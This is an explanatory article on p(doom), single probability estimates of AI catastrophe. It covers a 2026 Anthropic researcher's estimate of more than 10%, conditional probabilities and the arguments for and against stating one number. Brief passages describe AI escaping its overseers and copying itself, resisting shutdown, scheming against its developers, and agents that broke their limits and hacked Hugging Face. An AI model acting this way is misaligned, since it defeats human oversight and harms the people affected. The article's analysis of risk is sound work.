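# Single probabilities of AI catastrophe: the case for keeping them

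## What an unconditional AI catastrophe probability is

An unconditional AI catastrophe probability is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by a stated date, allowing for everything that might happen first, including efforts to prevent it. Forecasters commonly define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Several of the best-known estimates cover only extinction, the death of everyone. Researchers, executives and journalists often refer to these estimates by the slang name p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

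The figure that brought the practice to a mass audience came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried his post in full. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

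Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared that with 6.1 million for a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, so the argument was hardly new. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought that a year of startling AI news had made the public readier to react. He also noted that the public had picked up one of the most extreme views about AI risk, "moderate probabilities of mass extinction".

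Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, backed Hubinger and said that more senior employees were more worried. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a doom loop. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that President Trump had told reporters he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the post as a confession that people at a company believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping.

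Others suspected a sales pitch, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed much of the uproar to a difference in usage. People in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

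### What Hubinger claimed

That week, Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could" happen in the next few years. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both agree with either statement. Hubinger's second sentence, by contrast, gave a numerical probability for a specific event (AI kills all humans) by a specific date (within a decade, so by September 2036).

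The number is a subjective probability, or degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance thinks it is as likely as drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones. The number does not come from counting past cases, because there are none. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* also distinguishes degrees of belief from frequencies, and it warns that "doom" suggests something inevitable, whereas the figure is only the chance that the catastrophe happens. Someone who gives 10% thinks people will very likely still be around at the deadline.

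"More than 10%" is also a lower bound. Hubinger's post is compatible with a private estimate of 11% or 50%, and headlines that rounded it to "10%" reported a precise figure he had not given.

Hubinger also attached no condition to his figure, such as "if the companies carry on as they are" or "if there is no treaty". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported it as the chance "without proper safeguards", words that are not in the post. The added condition changes the claim and probably weakens it, because most people who worry about AI think the danger is greater without safeguards than with them. If Hubinger expects some safeguards to arrive in time, his figure already takes them into account.

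Newport also narrowed the claim, by taking "AI" to mean today's language models running as unsupervised agents with hacking tools. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own. He may be right, but a probability of catastrophe over the next decade has to cover whatever AI people build in that decade, so doubts about one design address only part of the question.

A *conditional probability* is the chance of an event assuming that something else happens. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to permanently lose control of it, and "if that happens then most people could die". His warning has two conditions, the second dependent on the first, and no number. Readers learn what he thinks would go wrong and roughly what would have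 to change, but not how likely he thinks it is that anyone will build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

A *scenario* describes one way catastrophe might happen, usually without a probability. In one that circulated in the same days, AI systems begin to improve AI faster than people can follow, and the resulting system escapes its overseers, copies itself, and then attacks infrastructure or helps someone make a biological weapon. Because catastrophe could also happen in other ways, the probability of any single scenario can be no higher than the overall probability of catastrophe, and a reader who finds one scenario far-fetched has learned little about the overall probability.

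### How conditional beliefs add up to one number

The law of total probability connects the conditional figures to the unconditional one. It is a rule of arithmetic: the unconditional probability is the average of the conditional probabilities, with each one weighted by how likely its condition is. With two branches, a treaty or no treaty, it reads:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given a treaty) × P(treaty) + P(catastrophe, given no treaty) × P(no treaty)

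Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2040. They agree about the technology. Both think the chance is 5% if the major powers sign a treaty limiting the most dangerous AI development, and 30% if they do not. But Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that the powers will sign, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance.

- Ana: 5% × 0.8 + 30% × 0.2 = 4% + 6% = 10%
- Ben: 5% × 0.2 + 30% × 0.8 = 1% + 24% = 25%

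Ana's estimate is lower because she is more hopeful about governments, but someone who heard only "10%" and "25%" would think she was less worried about AI. If the powers signed a treaty tomorrow, both would move to 5% without changing their minds about any technical question. They also agree that a treaty would lower the probability by 25 percentage points, which nobody could work out from either headline figure.

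The rule works for any number of branches, as long as they do not overlap and together cover every possibility. It can also be used to work out a conditional probability from an unconditional one. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at 10%, thinks that only a superintelligence could cause it, and gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in that time. To be consistent, that person must put the chance of extinction at 20% if superintelligence arrives, because 20% × 0.5 = 10%. Someone who gives both 10% and 20% figures may therefore be answering two different questions consistently.

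### Where the term p(doom) came from

The programmer Tim Tyler used "p(DOOM)" in a 2010 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and dates the first use to about 2009. He was criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. He argued that an organisation that raises money to save the world from doom has a motive to exaggerate the chance of it, so it is a poor source for an estimate. Critics made much the same charge against Anthropic sixteen years later.

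The term then almost disappeared from written sources until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in one of a series of written conversations hosted by MIRI. Shah may have coined it independently. It came into general use after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the next spring, as well-known scientists began to give figures in public. Among them was Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who many people assume coined the phrase, dislikes it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that he spent twenty years persuading people to stop swapping made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and they then invented p(doom) and swapped that instead. In the autumn of 2026, the economist Tim Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream"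 in *The problem with P(doom)*.

Formal surveys were asking the question before the slang caught on with the public. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked AI researchers several versions of it. One asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, with no deadline and no assumption about policy. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave much higher answers. The survey predates several generations of far more capable systems, so its results are better read as a record of what researchers thought then than as what they think now.

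*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk that Soares, MIRI's president, gave in March 2026. The poll reused the researchers' question with the added condition that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

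The gap between that result and the researchers' 5% does not show that the added condition made the difference. The people polled had chosen to hear a speaker who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the poll used bands while the survey let people write any number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two. Kestin and Soares list these differences and the added condition as possible reasons for the gap, but their data cannot separate them. The ten self-described experts in the room moved the other way or not at all, though ten people are weak evidence.

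### The numbers now in circulation

Publicly stated probabilities of AI catastrophe differ in size and in the outcome they refer to. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that "doom" can mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists other meanings that differ by date and condition, such as death within five to ten years or death shortly after superintelligence arrives. The table sorts some current figures by these features.

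| Who | Chance | Event | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, to the BBC | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | within a decade | none | Constantin |
| AI forecasters in the AIRO project | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | none | Harford |
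| Elon Musk | around 20% | "doom" | none | none | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom" | none | none | Scribner |
| Experts polled by MIT and the University of Queensland | 21.5% | catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | current business path | Scribner |
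| Harvard audience, after the talk | median in the 60–80% band | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | companies largely unimpeded | Kestin and Soares |

Only the first three rows fit the definition fully, with a definite event, a deadline and no condition, so a reader can compare them even though their events and dates differ. AIRO, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI programs as forecasters and involves Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions. Its event is broader than Hubinger's, since any extinction would also kill a billion people, and its deadline is later. Anyone consistent must therefore give AIRO's event at least as high a probability as Hubinger's. Hubinger's stated view commits him to more than 10% for AIRO's event, while the AI forecasters give it less than 5%, so they disagree by a factor of at least two.

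This can't be done with the undated rows. The chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, so an open-ended 20% like Musk's is compatible with either 15% or 0.1% by 2036. Amodei's figure has another problem, because people can disagree afterwards about whether things went "really, really badly". The last two rows are conditional, so using them in an unconditional figure requires an estimate of how likely the current business path, or an unimpeded industry, is to last.

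Some of the people who give these numbers put little weight on them. Hinton told CNN in August 2026, just after offering 10–20% himself, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing sceptic, calls every estimate a wild guess, but he ranks the risk well below nuclear holocaust without giving a number. Critics would replace the single figure with conditional probabilities or scenarios. Defenders say a single figure commits a person to a definite claim and lets others check that claim against events, bet on it, compare AI with other dangers and find out where they disagree.

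## The case for dropping the single number

Much of the criticism of single probabilities comes from people who are alarmed about AI. Isaac King and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think giving a single number muddles the argument for taking the danger seriously. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are far less alarmed, and they object on the political ground that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of a guess.

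### Unclear events and dates

King points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that each reading of the question leads to a different argument. Whether AI will kill everyone within ten years depends largely on whether today's language models can lead to general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Whether everyone would die soon after someone built a superintelligence depends on how hard alignment is. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us.

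A commenter under King's post imagined two people who both expect AI to take control away from humanity. One puts the probability of doom at 90% because she counts loss of control as doom, and the other puts it at 5% because he counts only the death of everyone. She concludes that he thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, when he expects one and considers it worth accepting.

Samuel Marks warned of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad and found "AI" too vague a name for whatever would cause the harm. The routes to catastrophe that Axios listed under "doom" range from a person using AI to design a biological weapon to an AI system that resists being shut down.

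The remedy is to name the event and the date. Hubinger did both, so most of this objection does not apply to his figure. Readers can still get a carefully worded forecast wrong, though. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then told her readers that the deadline was 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would be a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Being precise also takes more words, and someone who gives separate figures for extinction, loss of control and social collapse, each with its own date, is no longer giving a single number.

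King also thinks the number backfires with the public, because most people find both explicit probabilities and AI catastrophe odd and tend to reject both when they hear them together. He says people who warned about climate change and nuclear war mostly kept their probabilities in academic settings. He recommends plain sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

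Coxon's resignation post used nearly those words, so the events of September 2026 are a rough test of King's advice. According to Axios, the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger replied with his figure. But Hubinger was also a senior insider admitting that his company had no plan, and that alone might have had the same effect. The number also drew the scorn King predicted. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026) complained in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists treat a percentage from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. He wanted AI researchers to keep warning people but leave out the numbers.

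### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky gave five reasons for disliking p(doom) in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. The first was that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the chance of extinction given a particular course of action. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know the risk with the treaty and the risk without it. It could not learn either from Ana's 10% and Ben's 25% in the earlier example.

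The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also conditional. According to *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a reviewer who found the book overconfident, the thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. How confident readers should be in that thesis is a separate question.

The people who defended overall estimates in Yudkowsky's thread mostly accepted this point but kept the number. One called it "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing the risk of an AI takeover. Another said that anyone working to prevent a takeover should have a model that yields a rough overall prediction. The same person said they constantly think about conditional risks, such as the risk if AI systems secretly scheme against their developers and the risk if they do not.

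Yudkowsky also says that these figures are "pretty rough log-odds", and that people may harm their own thinking by forcing their intuitions into that form. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal amounts.

A commenter under King's post complained that anyone's figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make it compatible with almost anything. If the estimate is 10% and its odds could be off by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the true odds lie between 1 to 90 and 10 to 9, or a probability between about 1% and 53%. That range is very wide, but it excludes 0.01% and 99%. Most people would do better to state such a range than a single figure, as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends.

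He also argues that most people have never practised making calibrated forecasts, so they cannot express such a number meaningfully. He adds that people with equal numbers can hold very different views of how AI works, and that the number serves socially as a "weird astrological sign". King, on the other side of the argument, similarly reports that opponents turned the number into the label "doomer", while some worried people used a high figure to show that they belonged.

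Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, refused to give an interviewer his probability of AI catastrophe. He said he was not particularly confident in it and thought the habit of demanding quick guesses makes them seem more important than they are. Someone with low confidence can still answer by giving a wide range. His complaint about the habit is harder to answer, because an interviewer who asks for a number and moves on invites the audience to treat it as the main thing the guest knows.

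### The question Yudkowsky would ask instead

Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. One participant in the thread said that if general AI needs far more computing power than the leading models use, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt under a joint US-Chinese military treaty. If someone could build it by adapting existing models for less than $50 million, perhaps no policy would be enough. This answer shows that the participant's fears depend on the cost of building the technology, which a percentage would not have revealed. MIRI's own answer, in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), is that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe it otherwise expects.

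Other participants could not tell what the question meant. One asked whether the policy Yudkowsky had in mind was a UN treaty, American regulation, or a set of rules that the leaders of the top laboratories would somehow all adopt. They also asked why it had to be a single policy, since several insufficient ones might be enough together. Another participant thought a package could count as one policy.

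Participants also disagreed about the word "prevent". Every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and one participant asked whether Yudkowsky wanted that chance at 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another suggested the background risk of nuclear war as the standard. Someone else suggested that preventing extinction from AI should no longer be civilisation's top priority, and another recalled Yudkowsky saying he would accept any plan that brought the chance of doom down to 50%. One participant found all this pedantic, since nobody asks for a probability when told that a new hinge will fix a door. Another replied that it was more like asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years.

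Answering the substitute question therefore requires a probability first. Two people can name the same treaty while one thinks it leaves a 1% chance of extinction and the other 30%. The question also leaves out how likely governments are to adopt the policy, which was the only thing Ana and Ben disagreed about. It is useful alongside an unconditional probability but does not replace one well.

### Fatalism

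Some critics on LessWrong say that giving a probability without its conditions encourages people to watch passively when they could change the outcome. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% because they are sure that governments will step in when the danger becomes obvious. A listener who hears only "3%" may conclude that nobody needs to step in, and if enough officials think this way, the forecast will prove too low. Pessimistic forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. A national leader who says publicly that rival countries will never slow down signals to those countries that the leader's own country won't either.

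Defenders reply that the forecast already takes people's likely actions into account. People can predict their own choices. A lifelong non-smoker, for example, can put the chance of smoking a cigarette today at almost zero, even though they are free to smoke one. A bleak forecast also doesn't oblige anyone to give up. A surgeon who gives a patient a 30% chance of survival operates as carefully as one who gives 90%. And almost nobody has much individual influence over AI. If the difference between a person's best and worst conduct would change the probability by only a hundredth of a percentage point, a 10% estimate stays at about 10% whatever they do.

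The defence that one person can barely change the risk holds for an individual acting alone but fails for large groups. If each of 50,000 people could lower the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and their efforts added up, together they could lower it by five percentage points, halving a 10% estimate. Some critics add that people who reason alike tend to act alike, so anyone deciding whether to act is in effect deciding for many others. The defence is also weak for the few people who run AI companies or governments, such as Amodei, whose 25% estimate is partly a forecast of his own actions.

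A deeper difficulty arises if publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Let p be the published probability, and let f(p) be the true probability once governments have read it and reacted. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Suppose governments read a high figure as a sign that their rivals are racing, and so race themselves:

- if the published figure is below 15%, they cooperate, and the true probability is 5%;
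- if the published figure is 15% or more, they race, and the true probability is 30%.

A forecaster who publishes 5% will be right, and so will one who publishes 30%. Accuracy cannot settle which to publish, though everyone would be safer with the first. Now suppose governments react the other way, relaxing after a low figure and taking precautions after a high one. Publishing 5% makes the true probability 30%, publishing 30% makes it 5%, and no published figure is right. (If governments reacted gradually, one figure in between would be.)

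Conditional probabilities avoid the problem. A forecaster can publish "5% if governments cooperate and 30% if they race", and neither figure depends on how governments react to it. But probably no forecaster has nearly this much influence. Hubinger's post reached an enormous audience, and politicians reacted in opposite ways. Trump dismissed the danger, while Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening senators for a briefing on it. That is thin evidence, but it does not suggest that stating a number makes people resigned.

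### Double counting other people's views

People who estimate the risk often adjust their figures towards those of colleagues they respect. That is sensible for someone who wants to be accurate, but it distorts any average of the results. Suppose three researchers would independently estimate 2%, 30% and 30%, an average of about 21%. The first publishes 2%. The second averages that with her own 30% and publishes 16%. The third takes the average of the two published figures, 9%, averages it with his own 30%, and publishes 19.5%. The published figures average 12.5%, and the first researcher's opinion carries 62.5% of the weight only because it was published first.

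Geoffrey Hinton may be a real example. Bensinger and colleagues quote him saying that, if he were advising governments, he would call a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years reasonable. They also quote him saying "I actually think the risk is more than 50%" in a question-and-answer session in April 2024. The two figures could be consistent, since only the 10% has a deadline. But if he reached the 10% by giving weight to less worried colleagues, a pollster who averages it with those colleagues' own answers counts their views twice.

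People can fix this by saying whether their figure reflects only their own reasoning or also takes other people's views into account. The first kind is better for averaging, and the second is better for deciding what to do. Pollsters can help by asking people before they see anyone else's answer, though nearly all researchers probably know the famous figures by now.

Some critics would rather people shared their evidence than their conclusions. Suppose a pessimist moves from 90% to 50% after reading about a promising alignment technique. The new estimate still sounds alarming, but their odds of catastrophe have fallen from 9 to 1 to even. They are treating the news as nine times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that does not. That ratio is more useful to a listener than "50%", because the listener can apply it to a different starting estimate. However, working it out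 takes two probabilities.

### Whether a guess can justify public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government acting on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people its policy burdens. They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, which nobody would act on without seeing their evidence. They base their argument on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on openly releasing AI models, which would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from open models.

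They then look at the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and find three.

**Induction** means reasoning from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, and for car insurance the choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Tetlock has argued that the method still works for events that look unique. No country had ever left the eurozone when forecasters were asked whether Greece would, but they could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these bears on whether people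 can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

**Deduction** means reasoning from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids this way, even though no large one has struck in recorded history. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact must be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The nearest attempts estimate how much computing power a general AI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but they do not address loss of control.

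The remaining basis for an estimate is **subjective judgement**. Narayanan and Kapoor say it lets forecasters leave their reasoning unexplained, but they still need a basis for it. Their evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, the median was 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. The figures are now old, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point is that they were still far apart after so much discussion.

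They argue that good forecasting records in other areas do not make these numbers credible. Predicting elections well does not make someone's forecasts about aliens trustworthy, and no realistic record could show that a forecaster overestimates very rare events. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. And they expect the tournament's published medians to anchor later forecasters, so that estimates could converge without new evidence.

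An inaccurate probability is dangerous because the stakes are so high. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify halting AI development, so the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials can interpret such figures. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her figure was only 15%, which bewildered experts.

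Their conclusion is narrower than some readers suppose. They don't object to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic activity, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They largely agree that a unique event can have a probability. Shendruk cites them to support her view that the figures are "bullshit", which is a stronger claim than they make.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a broader argument, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek. He holds that every interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem, including the one that treats a probability as a personal belief. Extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or the arrival of a new kind of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability. The essay also uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction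 between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability, by funding a mixture of approaches and choosing cheap, reversible measures first.

Some of these objections have answers. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses the classification to make rough estimates of the chance that it won't. Critics can then dispute one part of an estimate at a time, although each part still requires a judgement. Some forecasters also use looser precedents than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss, such as what happened to the Neanderthals after they met modern humans, or how early governments tried to stop their own armies from staging coups.

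The argument about legitimacy is more vulnerable. Leaving AI companies alone is also a policy that depends on a belief about the risk, since hardly anyone would defend it if they thought the chance of extinction was 50%. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is safe enough to build, and most of those who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to take that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they set aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the risk. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under their essay, if the future is too uncertain to trust a forecast of catastrophe, it is also too uncertain to trust that claim.

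Another reader raised a problem that is harder to answer. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk. With asteroids, scientists can compare the danger if nobody acts with the danger if someone tries to deflect the rock. AI has no clear "do nothing" case, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. An unconditional probability needs no such baseline, since it covers whatever people do, but for the same reason policymakers cannot use it to work out how much a new policy would change the risk.

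Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that help across a range of possible risks, including a negligible one. They developed this proposal in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. According to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that disputes the comparison, they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal and to build resilience. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

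In the week after Hubinger's post, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded at length, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, to a series of cases in which AI agents had escaped their limits, including the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), they did not address the 10% figure directly. They argued that safety cannot depend on alignment alone. They would add close monitoring and human oversight of AI systems, AI tools to defend against AI attacks, and plans for recovering from the attacks that succeed.

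Those measures are worth having at almost any level of risk, so people can support them without an exact probability. But a long pause in AI development would be very expensive and would make sense only if the risk were high. A rule that policies must be worthwhile even when the risk is negligible therefore excludes a pause, however high the risk is.

### What defenders concede

People who keep using unconditional probabilities generally accept several of these criticisms:

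- A figure for "doom" with no stated event or date invites misunderstanding.
- The number cannot show which policy to choose, and conditional probabilities are more useful for that.
- The number is a judgement, and a precise percentage can make it look better founded than it is. Some defenders think that people whose estimates all lie between 10% and 90% waste their time arguing over 30% or 70%. They value the number mainly for separating that group from people who say 0.1%.
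- People use their numbers as badges, and pay them too much attention compared with the reasons behind them.
- Figures that people have adjusted towards one another are not independent evidence.

They do not concede that the number is meaningless, that people cannot forecast events they can influence, or that vaguer words would serve better.

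## The case for keeping it: numbers commit, words do not

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make AI policy without relying on anyone's probability of extinction, but they still have to describe the risk. They have used the word "negligible", and Kapoor has called the danger "not urgent or serious". Defenders of numbers reply that these are forecasts too, because calling a danger negligible gives it a low probability. Nobody can tell afterwards how good such a forecast was, because nobody knows how low the probability was meant to be. Two of their other claims have the same problem. They say that restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction, but not by how much, and that a good policy should suit a range of risk estimates, but not which range.

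### The probability behind a decision

People deciding whether to license AI models or leave the companies alone tend to act on a probability of catastrophe, even if they never state one. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument about foreign policy. It argues that nobody can back a high-stakes plan without believing it is likely enough to succeed for the expected benefits to outweigh the costs, so analysts should ask how to assess probabilities well rather than whether to assess them.

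Some arithmetic shows how much a decision reveals. Suppose a licensing scheme would cost $100 billion, and officials think it would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that chance is. Suppose they also value avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the scheme, the scheme breaks even when

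p × 0.1 × $100 trillion = $100 billion, which gives p = 1%.

Officials who adopt the scheme on these grounds are acting as if the probability were above 1%, and officials who reject it are acting as if it were below. Either group can refuse to name a figure, but that makes it harder to ask why they think the risk is above or below 1%.

This argument has limits. A decision shows only which side of the break-even point someone is on, so officials who put the risk at 0.9% behave like officials who put it at one in a million. Officials may also reject the scheme because they doubt it would work, or because they think the state has no right to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly of this kind, and it reveals little about the probability they have in mind. Some decision rules also don't use probabilities. Someone who always chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome needs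 to know what could happen but not how likely it is. Friedman and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they call it "logically impossible" to support a high-stakes decision without a view of its chances. But hardly anyone could live by the worst-outcome rule, because even everyday actions like crossing a road can end in death.

Most people who take a position on AI policy probably have a rough probability of catastrophe in mind, but that alone doesn't mean they should publish it. Describing the risk in words might work equally well, and defenders disagree about how useful a published figure is.

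### Full and partial defences

Full defenders of single probabilities think anyone who takes a public position on the risk should state an unconditional probability, revise it as evidence arrives, and expect others to grade it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the 2022 forecasting tournament because a repeat might produce different figures, but full defenders expect the figures to change. If forecasters gave the same answers after four years of rapid AI progress, that would suggest they had not been paying attention.

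Mikhail Samin defends much less in *In partial defence of p(doom)*. He puts the chance of extinction at around 80% but admits that he is "widely uncalibrated". He thinks two well-informed people gain little by comparing figures, and would do better to discuss how the world might survive and how likely various events are if others happen first. He defends the number as a way to reach everyone else. Most people have never heard the arguments and do not know how worried the field is, so he thinks an honest answer about how likely AI is to kill everyone gives them a reason to pay attention and naturally leads them to ask why. He would not try to spread the term p(doom), because he thinks it encourages people to copy the beliefs around them.

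Samin says that calibration does not matter for this purpose. His defence requires the speaker to be honest but not accurate, so the objection that nobody can justify these figures does little to weaken it. But because the defence does not require accuracy, it does not support a government that wants to base a law on one of these figures.

The commenter in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* who thought it "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate takes a position in between. They mostly work with conditional probabilities, and think the arrival date of powerful AI matters more to decisions than the overall chance of a takeover. On this view, the unconditional figure comes at the end of the useful work, but an expert who refuses to give it is evasive.

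### What readers hear in a phrase

Before President Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. Their written advice to Kennedy called this "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote it, expected readers to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Friedman and colleagues retell the story to show that the choice of one adjective can have serious consequences.

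In 1951 the CIA's estimates office reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who ran the office, later asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed a scale that gave each phrase a numerical range. "Almost certain" meant roughly 87% to 99%, "probable" meant roughly 63% to 87%, and "probably not" meant roughly 20% to 40%.

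But official definitions do not control how readers interpret probability phrases. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, published the results of an exercise with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They read sentences identical except for the probability phrase and gave a percentage for each one. They broadly agreed about "better than even", but their answers for most other phrases varied widely, and many fell outside Kent's ranges.

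In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found something similar when they tested statements from the UN's climate panel on members of the public in 24 countries. The panel defines its probability phrases numerically, but readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. The gap shrank when the researchers printed the numerical range beside the phrase. If people read AI companies' reports the same way, "very unlikely" will sound more alarming than the companies intend.

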